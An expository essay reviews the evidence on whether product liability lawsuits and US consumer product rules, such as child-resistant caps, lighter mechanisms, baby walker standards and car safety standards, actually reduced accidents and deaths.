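Lawsuits over cigarette fires mostly failed, but over the twentieth century it became much easier to sue the makers of other dangerous products. Manufacturers responded by redesigning some products, adding warnings to many and withdrawing others. Yet studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines have not found that heavier liability measurably reduced accident rates, and comparisons between states conflict. These studies could easily miss a modest benefit. They also provide little evidence about what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all.

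### From careless makers to defective products

In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue the manufacturer for negligence only if they had bought it directly from the manufacturer. This limit protected companies that sold through shops or dealers. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, trace it to an English case of 1842. New York's highest court abandoned the limit in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), after a wheel collapsed on a car the owner had bought from a dealer.

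Victims still had to prove negligence, which was hard when the evidence was inside the manufacturer's factory. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court ruled for her under existing negligence law, but Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody could prove carelessness. He thought this would prevent injuries and compensate victims. The court adopted his view in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, after a home power tool threw a piece of wood at its user's head. Two years later, the American Law Institute included a similar rule in section 402A of its influential summary of tort law, and courts across the country adopted it.

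The new rule was less strict than its name suggests, because the victim still has to show that the product was defective. The defect can be in the design, the warnings, or the manufacturing, as with a cracked bottle. To decide whether a design is defective, courts essentially ask whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

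Some courts went further. In 1982, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a company could be liable for not warning of a danger that nobody could have known about when it sold the product, though the court narrowed that ruling two years later. State legislatures had also begun limiting lawsuits in the 1970s, and they passed most of these laws after liability insurance suddenly became expensive. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) cites a government report that premiums for some commercial policies rose by 300 percent between 1984 and 1986.

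### Priest's argument from accident rates

In 1988, George Priest pointed out that if expanded liability had made products much safer, accident rates should have fallen faster in the 1970s and 1980s, when lawsuits against manufacturers multiplied. He found no sign that they had.

The national figures support him. Accidental death rates fell by about 2.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1992, roughly the same pace as between 1944 and the early 1960s, before strict product liability. New federal safety agencies were also operating in the later period, so even a somewhat faster decline would not clearly have been due to the courts.

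This argument rules out a very large effect, but not a smaller, useful one. Most accidental deaths have nothing to do with a defective product. Suppose defective products caused one death in twenty, and the expansion of liability prevented a fifth of those deaths. The total would fall by 1 percent, which is less than it usually fell in six months and too little to notice in the national trend. At the 1992 death rate, that would still be nearly 900 lives saved a year. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, accept that Priest's data could hide a small decline, but they find his study suggestive.

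An earlier study by Richard Higgins looked at deaths from home accidents as state courts dropped the rule that only direct buyers could sue. Deaths fell where people were less educated and rose where they were more educated. Liability might help most where buyers know least about the risks, which could explain the fall but not the rise. Higgins also counted deaths from all home accidents, including those that did not involve a product.

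### States that limited lawsuits

Tort reform allows a better test because states changed different rules in different years. Rubin and Shepherd compared states from 1981 to 2000, counting all accidental deaths except those on the roads. Carvell and colleagues covered 1981 to 2004 and also left out drug overdoses. Both studies adjusted for income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and the supply of hospital beds, and for changes common to all states in a given year.

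| Reform | Rubin and Shepherd, main estimate | Rubin and Shepherd, with state trends | Carvell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2%† | −0.3%† |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9%† | −1.6%† (includes caps) |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1%† | Not tested |
| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7%† | Not tested |
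| Deducting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% | +4.4% |
| Limits on joint and several liability | +2.1%† | −1.4%† | −3.4% |

The figures are changes in the accidental death rate. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Rubin and Shepherd conclude that the reforms as a group were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths over the twenty years. They suggest three reasons but do not test which of them mattered. Lower legal costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, more doctors may have moved to states that limited lawsuits, and people may have been more careful because they could expect less compensation.

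Most of Rubin and Shepherd's results depend on the assumption that death rates in different states would have moved in parallel without the reforms, although they describe the results as robust. When the analysis allows each state its own trend, only the harmful effect of deducting insurance payments remains statistically significant. The effect of limits on product liability, which made up the largest item in the total at 16,841 deaths prevented, disappears completely. This makes the figure of 24,000 hard to rely on, but it does not prove that the reforms did nothing, because state trends can absorb part of a real effect that builds up slowly.

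Another of their checks gives implausible results. Because deaths may have influenced the laws, they predicted each reform from the share of Republicans in the legislature and the number of people in the legal profession. By this method, they estimated that limiting interest on damages for the period before judgment cut accidental deaths by 58 percent.

The consumer group Public Citizen, which opposes limits on lawsuits, attacked an earlier draft that had estimated 14,222 fewer deaths. Its criticisms, in Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005), are of uneven strength:

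- The study left out vehicle deaths, which cause many lawsuits. In the published version, adding them halves the effect of caps on pain and suffering and removes the effect of stricter proof for punitive damages, but leaves the main estimate for product liability almost unchanged.
- The effects came too quickly, since a tort case takes about two years to reach a verdict. This is a fair objection to any claim that products changed within a year. Insurers could lower premiums sooner, however, because they set them by the claims they expect.
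- Many of the deaths had no connection with a product or service. This is the most serious problem. Falls were the largest group, and poisonings, which seldom lead to lawsuits, grew from 9 to 28 percent of the deaths.

Carvell and colleagues avoid some of these problems by excluding overdoses and allowing for state trends. They study joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. If a court found a rich company 10 percent responsible and the other defendants had no money, the company could have to pay all the damages. Most reforms allow this only when a defendant bears a large share of the blame, commonly at least half. The rule matters for products because about two-thirds of product liability suits in the largest American counties in 1992 named more than one defendant.

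Deaths fell by 2.8 percent after these reforms, or by 3.4 percent after allowing for other reforms. The fall was 2.9 percent in the first five years and 4.6 percent later, which fits with people taking time to learn the new rule. Carvell and colleagues think the old rule made defendants with less money careless. If a landlord would pay for every fall on an icy staircase, the contractor who was supposed to clear the snow had little reason to be careful. After the reform, the landlord had a reason to bring the contractor into court.

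On this explanation, deaths fell because more people faced the threat of a lawsuit. Rubin and Shepherd hold nearly the opposite view, that a weaker threat saved lives. Carvell and colleagues did not observe whether anyone took more precautions, but deaths outside hospitals fell about as much as deaths overall, so better medical care is unlikely to explain the decline.

Both studies found that deaths rose when courts deducted a victim's insurance payouts from the damages. This reform reduces what the injurer pays, so the result supports the idea that liability deters. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of research on childbirth, describes a study of American hospitals from 1994 to 2007 in which preventable complications also rose after this reform, but fell after limits on joint and several liability.

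Another study of medical care shows how lower liability can help some people and harm others. Among 67,966 older patients with broken shoulders, surgery was more common in states with lower liability. Each percentage-point increase in the surgery rate was associated with increases of 0.32 points in treatment success and 0.21 points in deaths, according to *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability*. But surgeons and manufacturers respond to different pressures, so neither result is strong evidence about consumer products.

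Comparing states is a poor way to test whether lawsuits change product design, because a company that sells the same lawnmower in every state will not redesign it when one state caps damages. Carvell and colleagues found the clear benefits among children under six and people over 65, a pattern they think fits landlords preventing falls better than employers protecting workers. The pattern is not obviously evidence about manufacturers either.

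### Small aircraft

Small private aircraft should be a good test of whether product liability improves safety, because lawsuits against their makers grew so quickly. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Polinsky and Shavell report that Andrew Craig and Robert Martin found no matching improvement in safety. Martin's figures show fatal accident rates falling more slowly in 1970–1989, under strict liability, than in 1950–1969. This is weak evidence that liability did harm, because a decline often slows once companies have made the easiest improvements, but the figures don't show that the extra spending did much good either.

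Liability may even have kept dangerous aircraft in the air. A 2008 study by Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability reduced sales of new planes, so people flew older, more dangerous ones. But Craig reported that lawsuits had led manufacturers to write better flight manuals, which helped pilots fly more safely.

In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this age limit to test the effect of liability in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). They found that planes became less likely to have an accident after passing the limit, and that owners and pilots behaved more carefully. The right to sue had apparently created moral hazard by making owners and pilots less careful.

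The finding does not show that liability failed to improve aircraft design. A plane's basic design is the same just before and just after it turns 18, so the comparison mostly leaves out anything the manufacturer did when building it because of the threat of lawsuits. The finding also concerns pilots, who have unusual control over the danger. They can postpone a flight in bad weather, whereas a child can do little about a badly designed cot.

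### Cars

The policy researcher John Graham compared car deaths from 1950 to 1988 with the number of reported court cases about how well cars protected people in crashes. He found no detectable effect of liability on deaths. Reported cases are a crude measure of the legal threat, since companies settle most claims before a court publishes anything. Small improvements can also be hard to detect in aggregate death rates.

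Graham also studied five safety problems, including roll bars on Jeeps and Ford Pinto fuel tanks that could explode in a crash. Even without liability, bad publicity or regulators would eventually have brought about the improvement in each case. Ford, for example, changed the Pinto's tank after newspapers publicised the explosions and federal regulators opened an investigation. But liability often contributed to the improvements, and sometimes brought them sooner.

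Each side of the later debate quotes the half of this that supports its case, but both halves can be true, and the second matters for safety. If a redesign prevents 50 deaths a year and a lawsuit brings it forward by two years, the lawsuit saves 100 lives, even though the redesign was coming anyway. Graham's cases concern cars already on the road. As Schwartz notes, they do not cover the design of new models, when engineers and lawyers can deal with a danger before anyone sues.

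### Vaccines and medicines

Lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The economist Richard Manning found that the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Higher liability costs did raise its price. Congress set up a federal scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines, partly because it feared lawsuits would make vaccines scarce or too expensive.

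Vaccine makers had less freedom than most manufacturers to change their products in response to lawsuits, because they could not sell a new version until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. The vaccine is therefore a good example of how liability can raise costs without improving a product, but the same may not happen with products that a company can redesign in a few months.

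Liability has sometimes failed to stop the sale of a dangerous medicine and has sometimes driven a useful one off the market. Schwartz describes how Eli Lilly promoted the arthritis drug Oraflex in the early 1980s although it knew of deaths overseas, and withdrew it only after about fifty Americans had died. Bendectin was apparently the only effective drug for nausea in pregnancy. Its maker won almost every lawsuit claiming that the drug caused birth defects, but withdrew it anyway because of the cost of defending the suits.

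Neither case shows the average effect of liability. The Oraflex deaths happened under strict product liability, but they do not show how many other companies held back a dangerous drug for fear of being sued. A study of the drug industry by Judith Swazey found that liability had improved the information companies gave about their drugs but had a marginal effect on the drugs' design.

### What companies said they changed

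Surveys of manufacturers give a more favourable picture than accident rates do. Schwartz collects several from the 1980s:

| Survey | Improved products | Withdrew or held back products |
|---|---|---|
| Egon Zehnder, 101 senior executives, 1987 | Over half added safety features | 20% held back a product |
| Conference Board, 232 risk managers, first survey | 32% improved a design, 37% improved labels | Little negative effect overall |
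| Conference Board, about 270 chief executives, second survey | 35% improved safety, 47% improved warnings | 36% ended a product line, 30% held back a new product |

Egon Zehnder is a consulting firm and the Conference Board is a business research group. The figures for chief executives cover changes reported in response to liability claims their companies had faced. Smaller shares reported changes because of claims they expected.

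Executives complaining about lawsuits had reason to exaggerate the harm but little reason to exaggerate the benefits, which makes the improvements they reported more believable. According to Schwartz, the Conference Board apparently ran its second survey because businesses were unhappy that the first paid so little attention to negative effects. Only about one in seven of the chief executives approached for the second survey replied. The two surveys had different results on withdrawals, but almost the same share of companies reported safer products in each.

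Product liability is supposed to remove dangerous products from the market, and some consumer products did disappear because their chemicals could explode. Other cases are harder to judge. Monsanto, for example, decided not to sell a substitute for asbestos because it feared lawsuits. The company thought the substitute was an excellent product, but the Environmental Protection Agency had identified it as a possible cause of cancer.

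Researchers can also read too much into interviews. A 1983 study by the research organisation RAND concluded that liability was the most fundamental outside pressure on product design. Schwartz found that the study's details gave this little support, since only one of the nine manufacturers interviewed seemed to have made its designs significantly safer because of liability. No survey measured how many injuries the changes prevented, so a new warning label counted as an improvement even if nobody read it.

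### Is product liability worth its cost?

In 2010, the economists Polinsky and Shavell and two law professors debated in the Harvard Law Review whether lawsuits make products safer. Polinsky and Shavell think that liability adds little to the safety of many widely sold products because most of the pressure to make them safe already comes from elsewhere. When a car or drug is dangerous, journalists report on it, customers stop buying it, and regulators investigate. Car makers began fitting electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, before the government required it.

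The argument is weaker for products that few people buy. A local firm's faulty space heater may never reach the news, so lawsuits may be the main threat the firm faces. The argument does not apply to strangers, such as people living near a chemical plant, because they cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere. Even for a common product, liability can help if buyers and regulators miss a danger. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a lawnmower that lacks a shield to stop it from throwing stones.

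They then compare this limited benefit with the high legal costs. Manufacturers add these costs to their prices, which discourages people from buying useful products. Insurance also reduced victims' need for compensation, since about 85 percent of Americans had health insurance and many had other cover.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky reply in part that private aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, and that a handful of studies with crude data cannot justify abolishing a whole body of law. Customers often learn of a danger too late. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall. Lawsuits can also produce information that journalists and regulators use, so pressure from markets and regulators might weaken without them. And if lawsuits, markets and regulators all push companies to take the same precautions, that could be a reason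 to cut regulation rather than lawsuits.

They also doubt that insurance makes compensation unnecessary. In one example, a driver hurt by defective brakes loses $100,000, of which insurance covers $30,000. He settles with the manufacturer for $60,000 and keeps $30,000 after his lawyer and insurer take their shares. That is less than half of his $70,000 uninsured loss, but it could matter a great deal to him.

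Their best point is that the studies measure what happened when liability expanded, and cannot show what would happen if it disappeared. The economists Polinsky and Shavell answer in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that if negligence law had made companies take precautions, stricter liability should have made them take more. But in the simple theory of liability, to which Shavell contributed, a firm takes the same care under both rules if courts judge care correctly. Negligence law could therefore have produced most of the safety gains before 1963, leaving little for strict liability to add. Polinsky and Shavell's answer has some force for aircraft, because manufacturers faced far more expensive litigation as well as a new rule.

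Polinsky and Shavell also say that their critics exaggerate their position. They did not propose ending liability for every widely sold product, and they accept that liability may affect safety more for ordinary products than for the three in the studies. They note that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has to prove their case. Goldberg and Zipursky think people who want to remove an established right should need strong evidence. Polinsky and Shavell think supporters of an expensive system should have to show that it works, and that courts have mostly assumed it does.

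The other part of the reply is about justice, which accident statistics can't settle. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a child who bites into a nail in a tuna sandwich. A regulator could fine the manufacturer and customers could switch brands, but neither would make the company answer to the child it had injured. They think people have a right to demand this, and that it is valuable for a person of modest means to be able to hold a large corporation to account.

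Polinsky and Shavell respond that lawsuits often serve this purpose badly. The people who made the careless decision may pay nothing, because the company's insurer pays, and some of the money may go to the victim's insurer. These are good reasons to doubt that the present system delivers justice reliably, but they don't show that the child has no claim.

### Removing liability from the roads

No American state has abolished all liability for defective products, but some places have removed much or all of the liability for injuring people with a car. Under no-fault insurance, injured people claim from an insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and lose some or all of their right to sue the careless driver. If liability deters careless driving, deaths should rise after a place adopts no-fault insurance.

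Schwartz reviews the studies published up to 1994. In the United States, Elizabeth Landes and later Frank Sloan and colleagues found large increases in deaths, but four studies published between theirs found none. Marc Gaudry and Rose Anne Devlin studied Quebec, which abolished lawsuits over road injuries entirely. Ian McEwin and Peter Swan studied New Zealand and Australia's Northern Territory.

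| Place | Study | Effect on road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States, strong no-fault laws | Landes, 1980 | More than 10% higher |
| United States | Four studies, 1985–1992 | No increase |
| United States, laws that bar a quarter of claims | Sloan and colleagues, 1994 | 18% higher |
| Quebec | Gaudry | 7% more fatal accidents |
| Quebec | Devlin | About 10% more fatal accidents |
| New Zealand and Northern Territory | McEwin | 16% higher |
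| New Zealand and Northern Territory | Swan | 20% higher |

The American studies are the hardest to interpret. Most no-fault laws there still let people sue over serious injuries, so drivers kept much of their liability for fatal accidents. Critics also found faults in Landes's methods. Quebec and Australasia restricted lawsuits more fully, and the results there all suggest that this increased deaths, but other things changed too. Deaths in New Zealand fell after it ended lawsuits in 1974, because the government required seat belts and motorcycle helmets, and oil crises reduced driving. The estimates of a 16 or 20 percent increase depend on how well the researchers allowed for those changes.

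When no-fault insurance replaced lawsuits in Quebec, insurers also stopped charging teenagers higher premiums. Gaudry attributes most of the extra deaths to the change in premiums, and regards it as separate from no-fault. Devlin thinks flat premiums were a natural part of the scheme, and that guaranteed compensation also made drivers less careful. Premiums can make a large difference. In California, as insurance for teenagers became more expensive in the 1980s, their share of drivers fell from 7 to 5 percent and their share of injury accidents from nearly 17 to 12 percent. Some of liability's effect on road safety may therefore come from keeping dangerous drivers off the road rather than from making people drive better.

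If the threat of a lawsuit affects even drivers, who already risk their own lives in a crash, it could affect manufacturers more. But unlike drivers, manufacturers can also lose customers, which gives them a reason to be careful even without lawsuits.

Laws that let victims sue a bar for serving a drunk driver are more like product liability, because the defendant is a business selling something dangerous. Schwartz cites two studies that found fewer road deaths in states with such laws. One estimated that the laws save between 800 and 4,000 lives a year. Because that range is so wide, the estimate is much stronger evidence that the laws reduce deaths than of how many they prevent.

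## Did product rules and voluntary standards make consumer products safer?

Rules for particular products have saved many lives. The targeted injuries fell sharply after child-resistant lighters, baby walkers that stop at the top of the stairs, and hair dryers that cut the current in water came into use. Cars are by far the largest case, with safety equipment probably saving several hundred thousand people. It is much harder to find any effect of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) as a whole on national accident rates.

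People sometimes take less care when a product becomes safer, which economists call offsetting behaviour. It is the main argument against safety rules, but in most of these cases it seems to have cancelled only part of the benefit.

### What the CPSC can do

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to cover most household products, but not cars, food or medicines themselves. *Does the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission make a difference?* (Zick, Mayer and Snow, 1986) lists the agency's four tasks: researching hazards, helping industry write voluntary standards, setting mandatory standards when necessary, and recalling dangerous products.

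Since 1981, the law has barred the CPSC from issuing a mandatory standard if a voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to follow it. In 2008, Congress made an exception for nursery products such as cots and baby walkers, and ordered the CPSC to write mandatory rules for them.

Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company that learns of a serious defect in its product to report it to the CPSC (Mondaq, *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*). The company then usually agrees to a recall, after which nobody may legally sell the product. Recalls work much better on products in shops than on those already in people's homes. According to figures the CPSC presented in 2017, companies had fixed or taken back only about 6 percent of the recalled products that consumers owned.

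In May 2025, President Trump fired the three Democrats among the agency's five commissioners, and the remaining two asked Congress for a $135 million budget that assumed the health department would absorb the agency (Arnold & Porter's *The Ins and Outs of CPSC* (2025)). Only Congress can approve that move. Before one of the two remaining commissioners resigned in August 2025, they voted to hand almost all of the Commission's powers to the chairman. The resignation left Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only commissioner for about a year, although the law requires three for a quorum. The Senate confirmed two new commissioners in August 2026 (Product Law Perspective (2026)). A month later, an appeals court upheld the firings (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026)).

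Consumer Reports' *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026) argues that the CPSC has become smaller and slower, and that important safety rules have stalled or been withdrawn. Feldman claims "unprecedented enforcement results" in the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Both could be right, because an agency can pursue more violations of existing rules while writing fewer new ones. But if no rule covers a hazard, enforcement cannot remove it until someone has reported a defect.

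### Home accidents before and after 1972

Death rates from home accidents had been falling for decades before the CPSC existed, and they kept falling afterwards. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), Viscusi looked for a break in the trend. Neither the national figures nor the CPSC's injury data on particular products showed a clear benefit, so he concluded that any effect was too small to estimate reliably. This was not very surprising, since the agency's rules covered only a small part of the problem.

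Zick and colleagues reached a very different answer using home accident death rates by state from 1961 to 1982. They estimated that the CPSC prevented 17,941 deaths between 1973 and 1982, far fewer than the Consumer Federation of America had claimed. Their estimate works out to about 1,800 deaths a year, or roughly 7 percent of home accident deaths at the time.

This estimate is probably too high. Many home deaths do not involve a defective product, and the CPSC's first chairman told Congress in 1976 that standards could prevent only 15 to 25 percent of product-related injuries. State-by-state figures help little, because the CPSC began work in every state at once.

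A small benefit might not show up in Viscusi's national figures, just as it might not in Priest's figures on product liability. Preventing 1 percent of home accident deaths would have saved about 240 people a year. NBER's *Reducing Accidents is Key to Lower Child Mortality* (1999) reports that death rates among children aged 5 to 14 fell by 48 percent between 1960 and 1990, with a growing share of the improvement coming from fewer accidental deaths. The economist Sherry Glied lists CPSC standards and state laws requiring child seats in cars among the possible causes. Following one product at a time helps separate these causes.

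### The dispute over child-resistant caps

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 called for packaging that most children under five would find hard to open but most adults would not. The Food and Drug Administration required it for aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. The CPSC then took over the programme and extended the requirement to most oral prescription drugs in 1974.

Fewer young children died of poisoning in the years that followed. Bragg (2025), in *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*, gives these figures for children under five:

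| Year | Deaths | Deaths per million children |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 216 | 12.6 |
| 1973 | 149 | 8.9 |
| 1980 | 73 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 49 | 2.6 |
| 2018 | 17 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 90 | 4.9 |

The table cannot show how much of the fall in deaths came from the caps, partly because it starts in the year of the first rules. Deaths fell by almost a third between 1972 and 1973, before most prescription drugs had to have the new packaging.

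Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that child-resistant caps had not worked for aspirin. Aspirin poisonings showed no significant drop beyond their existing trend, while poisonings from other painkillers rose. Viscusi suspected that some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open. Parents may also have believed the bottles were "childproof" and become more careless with all their medicines, including those without child-resistant caps.

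The rate of painkiller poisonings among children under five rose from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, according to a passage from Viscusi's article reproduced in Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*. After allowing for higher sales, Viscusi attributed 47 percent of the increase to an unexplained shift that began in 1972. With about 16 million children under five, that share would be roughly 3,000 extra poisonings a year. But the shift is only indirect evidence that parents became more careless, because nobody had recorded where they kept their pills. Viscusi acknowledged that other changes in behaviour during the 1970s could have contributed.

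*Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children*, a 1979 article in a medical journal, had already reached the opposite conclusion about aspirin. It compared the years before the rule with the two or three years after it, and estimated that the packaging had reduced the number of children who swallowed baby aspirin by 45 to 55 percent. Viscusi instead looked for a break in the trend, so he did not attribute to the packaging a decline that was already under way.

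The strongest evidence for child-resistant caps concerns deaths from prescription drugs. *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) analysed death rates among children under five from 1964 to 1992. After allowing for drug consumption and the general trend in child safety, it estimated that the packaging had reduced the death rate by 1.4 per million, or up to 45 percent. That is about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992, or 24 a year. A later study by Rodgers found a 34 percent reduction in deaths from aspirin.

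### Why Viscusi and Rodgers disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because Viscusi's main results concern poisonings, most of which children survive, while Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that delays a child for a few minutes may not prevent a poisoning, but it may give a parent time to arrive before the child swallows a fatal dose. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, describes the packaging as a delay that gives adults time to step in. The caps could therefore have saved lives even if just as many children got into the medicine.

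Poisonings are also harder to count than deaths. If parents became more likely to call a poison centre during the 1970s, the recorded rate would have risen even if no more children were swallowing pills. That could have hidden a fall in aspirin poisonings and exaggerated the rise for other painkillers.

Rodgers also had nineteen years of data from after the prescription rule, whereas Viscusi had less than a decade. The longer period matters because families kept old bottles at first and pharmacists took time to change their habits.

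If parents became careless with medicines that had no special caps, as Viscusi argues, Rodgers could have missed the resulting deaths by studying only prescription drugs. But the CPSC's total, which includes poisonings from both kinds of packaging, fell by about two-thirds between 1972 and 1980. Any deaths added by carelessness must have been few compared with the deaths prevented, whatever prevented them.

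Rodgers worked for the CPSC, which had an interest in showing that its rule worked. According to *Chasing red herrings*, the agency's staff have also made a larger claim, that the packaging saved more than 900 children. But Rodgers's design is better suited than Viscusi's to testing whether the caps saved lives, and Viscusi's results do not contradict Rodgers's. The caps probably prevented a few hundred deaths, though careless parents reduced the benefit somewhat.

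Adults still bypass protective packaging. In 2017, five American poison centres asked callers how young children had got hold of prescription pills. In more than half the cases, an adult had taken the pills out of their original container, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (2020).

Deaths rose from 17 in 2018 to 90 in 2023. Narcotics and related drugs caused 10 of the deaths in 2018 and 66 in 2023. Qin (2020) notes in *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* that this category can include illegal drugs, which do not come in child-resistant bottles. The rise therefore does not mean that the caps have stopped working.

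### Lighters that children cannot easily use

Lighters provide better evidence on whether parents relax when a product is made safer, because researchers studied families before the rule took effect. In 1990, the manufacturer BIC commissioned Viscusi and Gerald Cavallo to place child-resistant test lighters in 200 homes with young children. Parents' concern about safety fell by 37 percent, and almost half thought such a lighter would make parents less careful about where they left it.

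But the mechanism worked well enough to outweigh this. In tests, 38 percent of children could operate an ordinary lighter after a demonstration, compared with 5 percent for the child-resistant one. Children would have had to get hold of lighters more than seven times as often for the new design to do harm. The mechanism also resets after each use, so parents can't leave it disabled the way they can leave the cap off a medicine bottle.

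The CPSC made child-resistant lighter mechanisms mandatory from July 1994. A lighter passes the test if at least 85 percent of a panel of children under five cannot operate it in two five-minute attempts, with a demonstration in between.

Before the rule, emergency rooms treated 5.3 injuries from lighters a year for every 100,000 children under five. The average rate from the rule's introduction to 2019 was 78 percent lower, compared with a 37 percent fall among adults. Adult injuries probably fell mainly because fewer people smoked. If young children's injuries would otherwise have followed the adult trend, the rule reduced them by 71 percent. Injuries among children aged 5 to 17 also fell faster than those among adults, although the designers were not trying to protect that age group.

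The 71 percent estimate rests on only a few years of data from before the rule. Recorded injuries among the youngest children had more than tripled between 1990 and 1993, so some of the later drop may have been a return to normal. Emergency-room records also miss most people who die in a house fire that a child started. Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) instead used fire department records to compare fires started by children under five with those started by older children, and found a reduction of 58 percent. This may be an underestimate, since the rule seems to have helped older children too. These studies, together with the fall of almost 90 percent in home deaths from playing with fire since 1980, make the lighter rule one of the clearest successes of American product regulation.

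### Refrigerators, baby walkers and hair dryers

Early refrigerators had latches that could not be opened from inside, and children who climbed in to play suffocated. Congress passed a law in 1956 requiring new refrigerators to open from inside, starting in 1958. To find out what a trapped child would do, researchers shut 201 children aged two to five in a test enclosure. About a quarter made little or no effort to get out, and a handle or knob would not have saved them. Many others pushed, so the rule required a door that opens under moderate pressure. Manufacturers mostly replaced the latch with a magnetic seal. The law did not cover refrigerators already in use, which remained a danger for decades, especially after their owners threw them out.

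Baby walkers, which let infants roll around before they can walk, caused far more injuries. Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues (2018), in *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States*, found that three-quarters of the infants treated in emergency rooms had fallen down stairs. The industry's voluntary standard, in place since 1986, did not deal with stairs. The CPSC began work on a mandatory rule in 1994, and in 1997 the industry revised its standard to require walkers that were too wide for a normal doorway or that gripped the floor at the edge of a step.

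Baby walker injuries fell from 20,650 in 1990 to about 3,200 in 2003. Falls down stairs dropped by 91 percent, more than other walker injuries, which suggests the new design helped. But paediatricians had also warned parents against walkers, and many families bought stationary play centres instead. The CPSC made the standard mandatory and stricter in 2010. Injuries were 23 percent lower in the four years after the change than in the four years before.

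A plugged-in hair dryer that falls in the bath can electrocute someone even when it is switched off. In 1987, under pressure from the CPSC, Underwriters Laboratories began requiring protection for dryers that were switched off, and in 1991 it extended its standard to dryers that were running. Manufacturers usually meet the standard with a device in the plug that detects current leaking into the water and cuts the power. Deaths from these accidents fell from roughly 16 a year in the early 1980s to about one a year or fewer by the late 1990s. Some of the drop was due to electrical codes, which had required similar protection for bathroom sockets in new homes since 1975.

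| Product | Who acted first | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighters | The CPSC, with a mandatory rule | 5.3 injuries per 100,000 children under five, 1990–1994 | About 1.2, 1994–2019 |
| Baby walkers | Industry, after the CPSC began work on a rule | 20,650 injuries, 1990 | About 3,200, 2003 |
| Hair dryers | Underwriters Laboratories, under pressure from the CPSC | Roughly 16 deaths a year, early 1980s | About one a year or fewer, late 1990s |

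Lawsuits do not seem to have started any of these changes. They may still have encouraged manufacturers to comply, since an injured customer's lawyer could use a company's failure to follow a published standard as evidence.

### Did safer cars make people drive worse?

The first federal standards under the 1966 car safety law applied to 1968 models. They required seat belts, brakes with a backup circuit, and steering columns that collapse instead of piercing the driver's chest. Engineers expected these features to save thousands of lives a year.

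In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that car safety standards had saved almost no lives. He used data from before the standards to estimate how road deaths varied with income, speed, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, then predicted what the death rate would have been in later years without the standards. The actual rate was about the same. Drivers and passengers had become less likely to die in a crash, but there seemed to be more crashes and more pedestrian deaths. Peltzman concluded that people in safer cars drove more dangerously. In *Safety at Any Price?*, a 1977 critique of mandatory standards, Oi accepted this result and thought it explained why safety rules generally achieved less than their designers had predicted.

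The idea is reasonable, but a complete offset requires a large change in behaviour. If new equipment reduces the chance that a crash kills a driver by 20 percent, crashes have to increase by 25 percent to cancel the benefit. Many drivers would not know how much safer their cars had become, and they would still have good reasons to avoid a crash that would injure them or wreck the car.

Critics also found weaknesses in Peltzman's statistics. Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's totals included motorcycles and trucks, which the standards did not cover, so a rise in motorcycle deaths could make the rules for cars look useless. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that his result depended on the mathematical form of the prediction, and that a reasonable alternative implied the standards had saved thousands of lives.

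Robertson then compared cars built before and after the standards and estimated that the rules prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. This comparison is more direct than a national forecast, though people who buy new cars may drive more carefully than owners of old ones. Robert Crandall and Graham found some signs of offsetting behaviour in national data, but a much larger benefit for people in cars.

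Seat belt laws allow a better test because states passed them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than the government had estimated, and did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

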